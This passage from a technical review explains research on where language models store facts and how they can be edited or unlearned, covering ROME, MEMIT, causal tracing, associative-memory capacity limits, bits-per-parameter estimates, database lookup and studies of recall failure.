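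This fits fairly well with the enrichment step that Geva and colleagues described a year later. But when Niu and colleagues traced grammatical choices, they couldn't distinguish an early stage from a late one, and they report that many individual facts don't show the two stages either. Tracing also measures hidden states, which are temporary results of the computation, so Meng and colleagues had to change the weights to connect a fact to them.

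### Rewriting one fact with ROME

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, is the best-known example of locate-then-edit. It treats the second grid of a feed-forward layer, the one that holds the values, as a memory like Kohonen's. To insert a new fact, ROME replaces this grid *W* with

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

- *k* is the subject's key. ROME runs the name through the model after various short random texts, records the activations of the layer's neurons at the last token of the name, and averages them.
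- *v* is the new value. ROME searches for an output of the layer that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains the same sort of thing.
- *C* summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying *k* by its inverse, *C*⁻¹, steers the change away from directions that other keys use heavily.
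- Λ is the gap between the value the researchers want and the value *Wk* that the old grid returns, scaled so that the new grid returns exactly *v*. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.

Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has one. The subject's key is (1, 1), the grid currently returns 2 for it, and the new value should be 7. Suppose other keys use the first number much more than the second, so that *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then *C*⁻¹*k* is (0.25, 1), its product with *k* is 1.25, and Λ is 5 / 1.25 = 4. ROME adds 4 × (0.25, 1) = (1, 4) to the two weights, which raises the result for the subject by 5. For a different subject with the key (1, 0), the result changes by 1, but it would have changed by 2.5 if ROME had split the adjustment evenly between the weights. Using *C* limits interference with other facts but doesn't remove it.

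A grid formed by multiplying one column by one row has rank one, which gives ROME its name. The product usually changes every number in *W*, if only slightly, so even a successful ROME edit doesn't confine a fact to a few neurons. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the change's rank-one structure can reveal which layer someone has edited.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, each with paraphrases and with similar subjects that the edit should not affect. An edit succeeds if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. For similar subjects, the true answer should remain more probable. The table gives the percentage of successes in GPT-2 XL.

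| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning (further training) of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three measures. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit. The scores are fairly lenient because the false answer only has to be more probable than the true one, not the most probable overall. Fifteen volunteers found the ROME-edited model's text less fluent than text from a model edited with a constrained form of fine-tuning, but more consistent with the new fact.

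ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), inserts many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. The paper reports that MEMIT can handle sets of edits 100 times larger than other methods.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

ROME's success appeared to confirm causal tracing, because Meng and colleagues had used tracing to choose which layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the link between tracing results and editing success fact by fact. Their result is the most serious objection to the locate-then-edit approach.

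They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completed correctly and measured each fact's tracing effect at different layers. They also used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers spread from the first to the last, and measured how much each edit raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits to it should work best at the layers where its tracing effect is strongest.

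Edits were not more successful at the layers where tracing found stronger effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME and MEMIT could change facts by editing layers 4 to 9.

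ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and changed the task to erasing or strengthening a fact. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Other checks with GPT-2 XL, another dataset and a different way of locating facts gave similar results.

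Tracing helped most when Hase and colleagues made the editing task resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject's name and editing the model to give the right answer anyway. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did. These results cover short prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and the researchers caution that larger models may behave differently.

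In their view, tracing shows where the hidden states carry information about a fact, which is a different question from where to intervene. They accept that tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average. Meng and colleagues had also found that ROME generalised best when they edited middle layers of GPT-2 XL, which agrees with their tracing results. But that agreement is between averages over many facts, which can match even if tracing doesn't show where to edit any particular fact.

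Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so an edit to a different layer can override what those layers add. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows that the edited layer can store the fact, but not that it did before the edit.

Niu and colleagues share these doubts about causal tracing but disagree with Hase and colleagues' broader lesson that understanding a model's mechanism may not always help researchers change its behaviour. They blame the narrow focus on feed-forward layers and expect that a fuller account, covering attention and whole circuits, would lead to better control. They may be right, but their paper doesn't include an editing method that provides this control. Researchers also continued to use tracing to choose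 which layers to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) used it on a toy model with only two layers, found a stronger effect in the first, and edited that one.

### Does the rest of the model's knowledge change too?

If an edit replaced the stored fact itself, the model's answers to related questions should change too. Researchers call these changes ripple effects. For example, if an edit changed the software engineer Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also say that he studied in the Boston area, not Dublin. In a 2023 evaluation cited by Niu and colleagues, edits carried over to paraphrases about 90% of the time but to implied facts like this one only about 50% of the time. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) similarly cites a 2024 benchmark of ripple effects for the finding that edits often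 fail to change answers to related questions.

Niu and colleagues added two stricter tests. The first checked whether an edit holds when the fact is stated in reverse. After ROME changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL wrote that the capital of Canada is Rome, but it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. The second checked whether an edit holds when a word is replaced with a synonym. One edited model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, ROME succeeded on at least 96% of the original prompts but did much worse on both new tests.

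The reversal test is weaker evidence than the synonym test. Meng and colleagues had said that ROME edits work in only one direction, and Elhelo and colleagues note that ordinary training has the same limitation, since models trained on "A is B" fail to infer "B is A". An edit that fails in reverse may therefore have changed the fact in the form in which the model stores it. But "toothache" and "tooth pain" mean the same thing, so an edit that affects only one of them has changed the model's response to particular words.

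Edits also have to leave other facts unchanged, which becomes harder as edits accumulate. The 2022 results for MEMIT come from inserting facts in one large batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) instead applied 2,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J one after another. The model's answers about similar subjects got steadily worse, and some of the new edits failed. ROME kept inserting facts successfully while the model remained stable, but it was more prone to single edits that destabilised the whole model. With MEMIT, the model forgot gradually for much longer before this happened. The sequential results are more relevant to maintaining a model when editors correct facts as they discover errors.

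### The same fact in different tasks

Elhelo and colleagues suggest a reason why edits carry over unevenly. They tested whether language models retrieve facts like a database, which gives the same answer about the capital of France whether the user asks an open question or chooses from a list, because both requests read the same entry.

They first followed OLMo-3-7B through 105 checkpoints, which are publicly available versions saved during its training. They tested 230 facts, such as countries' capitals and companies' headquarters, with six tasks. The model had to continue a sentence, fill a gap, answer an open question, choose the right answer from four, choose a wrong answer, or judge whether a statement was true. If all six tasks used one store, a fact learned for one task should also appear in any other task the model could already do. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable combinations of fact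 and task, the fact had not appeared by the expected checkpoint. Stricter and looser definitions of learning gave 49.2% and 50.9%.

Facts that the model could already produce in its own words carried over to another task 40 to 90% of the time, leaving aside true-or-false judgements. For facts that it could only pick out or judge, the rate was 3 to 42%.

Separate storage could explain this effect, but task difficulty may account for part of it. The researchers counted the model as able to do a task once it got a quarter of the facts right. A weakly learned fact could lag behind on a harder task even if both tasks used the same weights. After statistically accounting for some facts and some tasks being harder than others, the researchers still found that success depended on the particular combination of fact and task. In the final model, this accounted for 23% of the variation.

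They then looked for the weights responsible in OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-2-9B. For each fact and task, they trained a mask, which selects neurons and attention heads to switch off. Training favoured small masks that met three conditions. Switching off the selected components had to destroy the fact on that task. Restoring their normal activations alone had to bring back the answer when placeholder text replaced the subject's name. The mask also had to leave other facts, and the same fact on other tasks, largely unaffected.

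Such masks existed in all three models. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the selected components cut accuracy on the target by 29 to 89%, depending on the task, and accuracy elsewhere by no more than 8%. The researchers measured this on prompts they had not used to train the masks, which makes it less likely that the results depend on exact wording.

Even so, the search was designed to find separate components. Training penalised any component that mattered to several tasks, and later masks for the same fact could not reuse a component from an earlier one. The result shows that some components are specific to one fact in one task, but not that they hold the whole fact. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other weights may contribute in ways the masks miss. A useful control would run the same search on an arbitrary division, such as two random groups of open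 questions about the same fact. If that search also found separate components, the separation would have little to do with tasks. The paper's main text doesn't report such a control.

Switching off the masks also affected models differently when they reasoned step by step. In tests of Gemma-2-9B on the countries of landmarks, removing a task's own components reduced accuracy by 20 to 72% for direct answers, but by only 12 to 30% for answers after reasoning. Removing a different task's components reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11 to 31% for answers after reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to use components that the model normally uses for other tasks.

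Someone editing a model may correct a fact in one format but leave it intact in another. Elhelo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper that observed this when researchers tried to make models forget information.

### Can a formula separate one memory from the rest?

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, make a stronger claim, that a formula can isolate individual memories from weights that many memories share. An engram is neuroscientists' term for the physical trace of a memory in the brain. For each weight grid *W*, the formula is

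*W*⁺ = *W*Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

where Σ⁺ summarises the inputs that the grid receives when the model processes the target material, and Σ⁻ summarises its inputs for everything else. The dagger marks a form of inverse that also works for grids without an ordinary one. The formula keeps the part of *W* that acts on inputs typical of the target and reduces the part that acts on other inputs. Subtracting *W*⁺ from *W*, usually after scaling it, should remove the memory. Like ROME, the method relies on a summary of a layer's usual inputs to protect other knowledge, but it changes every layer and needs no search for a new value.

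Much of the evidence comes from image models. In a network that sorts pictures into ten classes, removing the engram for one class sharply reduced accuracy on that class and left the others largely intact. The language model test used Llama 3.2 1B and TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget facts about invented authors. Exact memorisation of the material fell from 1.0 to 0.028. The best of eight competing methods, all of which retrain the model step by step, reached about 0.095. On privacy, where a model trained without the material scores 1, Kwon and colleagues' method scored 0.645 and the best competitor 0.955. They acknowledge that the strongest competing methods also do better overall, and present theirs as a faster alternative that takes about two minutes instead of tens of minutes.

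None of these tests isolated a single fact. They targeted whole classes of image, visual attributes such as glasses, and, in Llama, a large block of training examples. The formula also produces an "engram" for each part of any division of the inputs, even an arbitrary one, so getting an engram is no evidence that the model stores that memory as a unit. If the division covers all the inputs, the engrams add up to the original weights, at least in their effect on those inputs. Testing whether a memory is stored separately requires removing its engram and measuring what changes. In Llama, the results of removal support the claim that a body of material can be separated from the rest, with some loss of general ability.

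The method also points to different weights from ROME, which edits only the grid of values. In Llama, the engram was largest, relative to the original weights, in the grids that compute attention's queries and keys and in a feed-forward grid that controls which neurons become active. Editing only these grids worked about as well as editing all the grids, and unlearning failed when Kwon and colleagues left these out. The two results don't contradict each other, because removing a block of text is a different task from replacing one answer. But a model could lose access to a fact when its queries and keys change, even if the weights that supply the answer stay the same.

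## How many facts fit in the weights before they interfere?

Facts stored in the same weights interfere with one another. ROME has to correct for the keys of other facts, and a long series of edits gradually damages a model's other answers. Kohonen's memory stores every fact in one grid of numbers, and a short calculation of the interference shows that the number of facts the grid can hold grows almost in proportion to its number of weights. Experiments on trained language models have found the same relationship, although their estimates of how much each weight holds differ.

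### Interference in a single grid

Suppose the grid *W* stores *n* facts, each with a key *k* and a value *v*:

*W* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + … + *v*ₙ*k*ₙᵀ

The keys and values are random vectors of length one, with *d* numbers each, so the grid has *d*² weights. Querying it with the key *k*ⱼ returns

*Wk*ⱼ = *v*ⱼ + the sum, over all other facts *i*, of (*k*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ)*v*ᵢ

The right value comes back at full strength because the dot product of a unit vector with itself is 1. The other stored values also come back, as interference, each scaled by the dot product of its key with the key being looked up. For two different random keys, this product has a typical size of 1/√*d*, or about 0.03 for *d* = 1,000.

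Each unwanted value therefore comes back at about 3% of its strength. These values point in random directions, so they add up to an interference vector of length about √(*n*/*d*). With 20,000 facts, its length is 4.5, more than four times that of the value the query should return.

This memory would be useless long before that point to a user who needed the returned vector itself to be accurate. A language model only has to choose a word, so it can score the returned vector against every candidate value and pick the one that scores highest. This works because the interference spreads over 1,000 dimensions, and only a small part of it points towards any particular wrong value.

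The right value scores about 1. A wrong value *v*ₗ scores above or below zero for a few reasons. It overlaps slightly with the right value, and its own key overlaps with the query. Each of these contributes about 1/*d* to the square of its typical score. The other stored facts each contribute a product of two small overlaps, (*k*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ)(*v*ᵢ·*v*ₗ), which adds only 1/*d*², but there are nearly *n* of them. The typical size of a wrong score is therefore

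√(2/*d* + *n*/*d*²)

The right value has to score higher than every wrong one. The highest wrong score is usually a little below √(2 ln *n*) times the typical size of the wrong scores. The table shows the results for *d* = 1,000, which gives a grid of a million weights.

| Facts stored | Length of the interference | Typical wrong score | Highest wrong score (upper estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
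| 5,000 | 2.2 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 20,000 | 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 50,000 | 7.1 | 0.23 | 1.06 |

With 20,000 facts, the right value nearly always scores highest, but its score also varies by about 0.14, so a few facts in every thousand still come out wrong. With 50,000 facts, the best wrong value scores about as high as the right one, and roughly half the lookups fail. Once the keys and values are fixed, a fact that comes out wrong on one lookup will come out wrong every time.

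Setting the highest wrong score to 1 and ignoring the small 2/*d* term gives *d*² = 2*n* ln *n*. For *d* = 1,000, the limit is about 46,500 facts. Doubling *d* quadruples the number of weights and raises the limit to about 166,000 facts, or 3.6 times as many. The increase is less than fourfold because each added fact also adds a possible wrong answer for every other fact, which produces the ln *n* factor.

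This estimate agrees with an exact result from *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, in which Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved that the critical value of *d*²/(*n* log *n*) is 2 for random Gaussian vectors. Above 2, they can construct a grid that retrieves all *n* facts with high probability, and below 2, no grid can. By the reasoning above, the simple sum needs roughly four times as many weights as the best grid to retrieve every fact. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) proves the same threshold for a simplified version of the problem, which appears to be equally hard.

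We can also express the threshold in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one value out of 46,500 takes 15.5 bits, so a full grid holds about 720,000 bits in its million weights, or roughly 0.7 bits per weight.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that keys and values are random. At most *d* keys can be at right angles to one another, so a grid with no interference would hold just 1,000 facts. (A similar limit applies to searches of external memories.) Storing tens of thousands of facts requires keys that overlap a little.

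Each value must also belong to only one key. Otherwise, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) note in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, the capacity of this kind of grid can fall to about *d*. Suppose the grid stores the birthplaces of 20,000 people, divided evenly among 50 countries. Each country is the value for 400 keys, and each key's small overlap with the query raises or lowers that country's score. A wrong country's typical score is about √(400/1,000), or 0.63, and the highest of the 49 wrong scores is often above 1. This memory therefore handles a question with 50 possible answers worse than one with 20,000, even though it needs much less information.

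### Hopfield networks, old and new

The best-known classical memory of this kind is the network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. It stores patterns, with no separate values, and completes damaged ones. Each neuron is either +1 or −1, and the weight between two neurons is the sum, over all stored patterns, of the product of their states. The network starts from the damaged pattern and repeatedly sets each neuron to the sign of the weighted sum of the others until nothing changes.

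In the 1980s, physicists calculated that such a network can hold about 0.14 patterns per neuron, or 140 patterns for 1,000 neurons. This figure assumes random, unrelated patterns and allows a small share of the neurons in a recalled pattern to be wrong. Beyond this limit, recall fails completely.

The figure is much lower than the 46,500 facts in Kohonen's grid, but the tasks differ. A Hopfield network has to reproduce all 1,000 neurons of a pattern, whereas the grid's output only has to point more towards the correct item on a fixed list than towards any other. Nichani and colleagues credit this difference for the increase in capacity from about *d* items to about *d*².

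Modern Hopfield networks hold far more patterns because they exaggerate the difference between a good match and a poor one. They raise the overlap between a query and a stored pattern to a power, or put it through an exponential function. Squaring, for example, turns an overlap of 0.03 into 0.0009 but leaves an exact match at 1. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) summarises the main result, which is that with the exponential version the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the dimension, and one step is enough to retrieve a pattern. That step is mathematically equivalent to attention.

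The network's exponential capacity requires stored patterns that are reasonably far apart. More importantly, the network has to keep every pattern in full, so a million patterns of 1,000 numbers each take up a billion numbers. "Exponential" describes how many patterns the network can tell apart, not how many fit in a fixed set of weights. Attention can store patterns this way because it keeps a key and a value for every token in the context, but a feed-forward layer has no room to do the same for every fact in its training text.

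In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimated how much interference different matching rules produce when keys and values are random Gaussian vectors. They divided the squared length of the interference by the squared length of the correct value. With *N* items and keys of *d* numbers, this ratio is about *N*/*d* for Kohonen's memory, *N*/(2*d*) for a rule that sets negative matches to zero, as a feed-forward layer does, and *N*/exp(2√*d* − 2) for attention's exponential rule. With 100,000 items and keys of 128 numbers, the ratios are about 780, 390 and 0.0001.

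Feed-forward layers therefore use a much less precise matching rule than attention does, although designers could give them attention's exponential rule. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the imprecision is useful because it lets several unrelated facts share the same key. A layer of fixed size can then hold more knowledge, though retrieval becomes noisier. Attention benefits from precision because it has to find one particular token in the context.

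They offer this as a hypothesis. Their evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic replaced the usual rule in feed-forward layers with a more precise one called SoLU. Neurons then responded to fewer unrelated things, as the hypothesis predicts, and the model did worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. One comparison can't show that shared keys were the reason. Their measure also concerns the whole returned vector, but a memory can give the right answer even when interference makes up most of that vector, as the 20,000 facts in the table show.

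### Building layers that hold a given set of facts

Nichani and colleagues extended the theory from a single grid to feed-forward layers. They proved that a layer with *m* neurons, which has 2*md* weights, can store *md* facts, up to logarithmic factors. In their construction, the keys pass through a random first grid, and the layer then in effect compares them by a power of their overlap, as some modern Hopfield networks do. No design can do much better, because recording *n* unrelated facts, each with *M* equally likely answers, takes *n* log₂ *M* bits wherever the model stores them.

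They also studied a small transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. Each prompt contained a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens, and the model had to give the matching answer. They proved that such a transformer can answer every question if it has enough attention to pick out the subject and relation, and if either its attention weights or its feed-forward weights are roughly as numerous as the facts. When they trained models of many shapes on this task, the number of facts stored grew linearly with the total number of parameters, and a model could make up for a smaller feed-forward layer with more attention. Capacity alone is therefore no reason to expect a transformer to store facts in one part and not the other. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) also reports that trained one-layer transformers came close to the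 best possible capacity in some settings.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build layers from a list of facts. Each value first gets a short code. For *F* facts, about log *F* numbers are enough to tell the values apart, and a random projection can supply them. The first part of the layer turns a key into the right code, and the last weight matrix expands that code into a vector closer to the right value than to any other. The layer needs on the order of *F* log *F* parameters, which matches the theoretical minimum when the embeddings are evenly spread.

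Real embeddings tend to cluster, and crowded values are harder to tell apart. Dugan and colleagues devised a measure of this crowding that accounted for more than 97% of the variation in capacity, both in layers they constructed and in layers trained in the usual way.

To get a transformer to use such a layer, the team had to remove the connections that let information bypass it and fix some of the attention weights so that attention couldn't store the facts itself. A one-layer transformer then recalled over 99% of the facts in a synthetic test. Moving the values further apart inside the layer made room for more facts but made the layer harder for a transformer to use.

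A follow-up by Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, helps explain why capacity and usability can differ. They measured each fact's margin, the amount by which the right value outscores a rival. For evenly spread embeddings, the smallest margin in their constructed layer is at least

1 − *C*√(*F* log *F* / *md*)

where *C* is a constant. This has the same form as the calculation for Kohonen's grid, with a right score of 1, interference that grows with the square root of the number of facts, and *md* in place of *d*². A layer has stored all its facts once every margin is above zero. But attention doesn't deliver a perfectly clean key, because traces of other tokens come with it. When the researchers put a trained layer into a transformer, accuracy stayed low after the smallest margin had become positive and caught up only once the margin was clearly above zero. A memory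 filled to its theoretical limit would therefore fail in use, since a slight change in the query could tip many of its answers.

The paper's title comes from a proof that any feed-forward layer can be rewritten as a Kohonen-style memory of its own inputs and outputs, as long as it is possible to correct for overlapping keys. The correction resembles the *C*⁻¹ in ROME. This is an algebraic identity that holds whatever the layer does, so it isn't evidence that training builds up facts one by one in this way.

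Constructed layers also allow facts to be edited by replacing the whole layer. When Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the facts this way, the result scored nearly perfectly on a combined measure of changing the target facts and preserving the others, while leading editing methods scored as low as 30%. These tests used small transformers and artificial facts, and the method requires the transformer to look up those facts in the new layer. The editing experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J give little reason to expect that an ordinary language model confines fact lookup to one layer.

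### Bits per parameter

None of these constructions shows how much a trained language model stores. To measure this, researchers invent facts so that they know exactly how much information the facts contain.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the employer determined the city where they worked. Because the choices were random, the information is easy to count. Specifying one of 200 birth cities takes 7.6 bits, and specifying everything about a person except the name takes 47.6 bits. Partial knowledge also counts, so a model that gives the right city a probability of one half has stored 6.6 of the 7.6 bits. The total includes only names and attributes, not the wording of the sentences.

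They trained versions of GPT-2 with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, showing each model every fact 1,000 times. As the number of people in the training data grew, the stored knowledge peaked at just over 2 bits per parameter, regardless of the model's depth or width, and no model exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters would hold the details of about 40 million of these people.

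With 1,000 exposures per fact, other transformer designs had the same capacity, even models with no feed-forward layers. This fits the theory of Nichani and colleagues and is further evidence that attention can store facts. With only 100 exposures per fact, however, removing the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contained 704 bits (11 per token). Random data has no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorise it. The researchers calculated how many bits it would take to encode the sequences with and without the trained model, and counted the difference as memorised. The models memorised small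 datasets completely. As the researchers added sequences, the total memorised levelled off at an amount proportional to the model's size.

Both methods use the model's probabilities and give credit for partial knowledge, but they count different things. Morris and colleagues count everything that helps to predict the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the capacity used to learn English sentences, and in their main data the model has to learn each fact across changes in wording and order. The amount of training also differed. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so a model learning 100,000 sequences was trained on each one about 20,000 times.

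A direct comparison suggests that the counting method explains much of the gap. *Linger and Lose* (2026) tests models trained on facts about individuals, using both a version of Morris and colleagues' method and a measure that scores only the tokens carrying knowledge. On ordinary 16-bit models, the Morris-style figure was 1.55 to 2.13 times the knowledge-only figure, a range that includes the 1.8 ratio between 3.6 and 2. The Morris-style figure was also lower than the original 3.6, at 2.5 to 3.3 bits per parameter depending on model size, so the type of data or training probably matters too.

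The two figures therefore don't conflict. The 2-bit figure is the better guide to how many separate facts a model can hold, because it comes from counting facts. Both figures exceed the single grid's 0.7 bits per weight, but the comparison is rough because a transformer can adjust its embeddings to suit the facts and use several layers together.

Capacity depends only weakly on the precision of each stored parameter, provided it is at least 8 bits. Morris and colleagues found that going from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li compressed trained models to 8-bit parameters without losing any knowledge, but with 4-bit parameters the capacity dropped to 0.7 bits per parameter.

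The number of facts a model can store depends heavily on its training text. With 100 exposures per fact, Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were worthless text, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at the same number of exposures. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer first learns which answers suit a relation and only later which answer belongs to each subject. If asked for the capital of France partway through training, such a model names a capital, but not necessarily France's. A wrong answer like this can therefore come from too little training, even when the weights have room for more facts.

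These conditions make it difficult to say how much real knowledge fits in a model of a given size. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, because they believe those 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take far more, about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The two estimates cover different collections, and real facts rarely get 1,000 evenly spaced exposures. According to Jia and colleagues, the 2024 study also found that models store repeated versions of the same fact inefficiently.

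### Weights compared with a database

If capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, a model can avoid the limit only by storing facts outside its weights. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) formalized this in two theorems in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*.

For facts in the weights, the proof is a matter of counting. A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bP*) different settings. To be able to learn any possible set of facts, it needs at least one setting for each set. This gives

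*P* ≥ (number of names / *b*) × (sum of log₂ of the number of possible values, over all attributes)

In experiments by Houliston and colleagues, each person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, for a total of 31.2 bits per person. If each parameter effectively holds 2 bits, as Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a model needs about 16 parameters per person. This minimum applies to facts that could take any combination of values. When facts are correlated, a model can use the pattern to store them in fewer parameters, which the experiments confirmed.

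When it can look facts up in a database, a single transformer with at most eight blocks can provably answer every question about any number of people. Its parameter count depends only on the number of attributes and grows at most with the square of that number. The transformer identifies the attribute from the wording of the question and begins a database query for it. It then copies the name from the question into the query, and the database's reply into its answer. None of these steps requires the weights to store anything about the person.

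They also trained small transformers, with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, either to answer from their weights or to look facts up in a database. Models that answered from their weights needed about 8 more parameters for each additional fact to reach 95% recall, or roughly 1 bit per parameter. Models with a database stopped needing more parameters at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts than that, they memorised their training database instead of learning to look things up, and did badly when given a different one.

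The theorem counts only the model's parameters, and the database still has to grow with the number of facts. It assumes that every question follows a fixed template, such as "Where was [name] born?", that the question and answer fit within the model's context, and that the database is complete and correct and returns the right value whenever the query has the right form. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It also doesn't cover misspelled names, people who share a name, or questions worded differently from the templates.

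## Why do models fail to recall facts they have stored?

Lack of room in the weights seems to be a minor cause of factual errors in the largest models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. Many of their wrong answers concern facts they can reproduce in the right context. The main evidence comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, in which Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts.

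### Five profiles of a fact

Each fact links two names or other details in a Wikipedia passage. One passage, for example, says that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. An automated process built on Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ten questions about each fact:

- Two test encoding. One is a completion and the other a question, and both follow the passage up to the word "bassist", typically about 100 words.
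- Four test recall without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the bassist and two reverse questions ask for the band, once in wording close to Wikipedia's and once in everyday language.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

Every model answered each question eight times with thinking (text generated before the final answer) and eight times without, for a total of about 4.5 million answers. The encoding test counts only answers without thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, and a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample.

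Facts fall into five profiles based on whether they are encoded (the model passes either encoding task) and known (the model passes all four recall questions, with or without thinking). The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
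| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the paper's second version, Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%. These models fail to recall 26 to 34% of facts directly, and 11 to 12% even with thinking, figures that Calderon and colleagues also give in their August 2026 account for Google Research. The paper's first version gave 25 to 33% for direct recall, probably from the same results with the decimals cut off.

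The failure rate for direct recall depends heavily on whether a model must pass all four questions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but it passed all four for only about 65%. The direct questions are the fairer comparison because the answer is the same name as in the encoding tasks. By that measure, GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of the facts it encoded, compared with about a third when all four questions are required.

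Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but doesn't necessarily improve recall. In the Gemma 3 family, however, recall did improve with size. The share of encoded facts that the models recalled without thinking rose from about 6% at 1 billion parameters to 47% at 27 billion. Recall failures rose from 13% to 32% of all facts, because the largest model had encoded five times as many facts and still couldn't directly recall about half of them.

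### Could a model infer the answer from the passage?

The encoding test gives the model far more information than the recall questions do. If a model can work out the missing name from the passage, the test will count the fact as encoded even if the weights don't store it. A later failure to answer would then be mistaken for a failure to recall a stored fact.

Calderon and colleagues took several precautions against this. The missing name never appears in the part of the passage that the model sees. They selected for names that a reader couldn't easily guess, and only 36% of the candidates passed a further round of checks. They turned thinking off so the model couldn't reason in writing before answering. When they raised the pass mark from more than half of the gradable answers to more than 99%, the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts.

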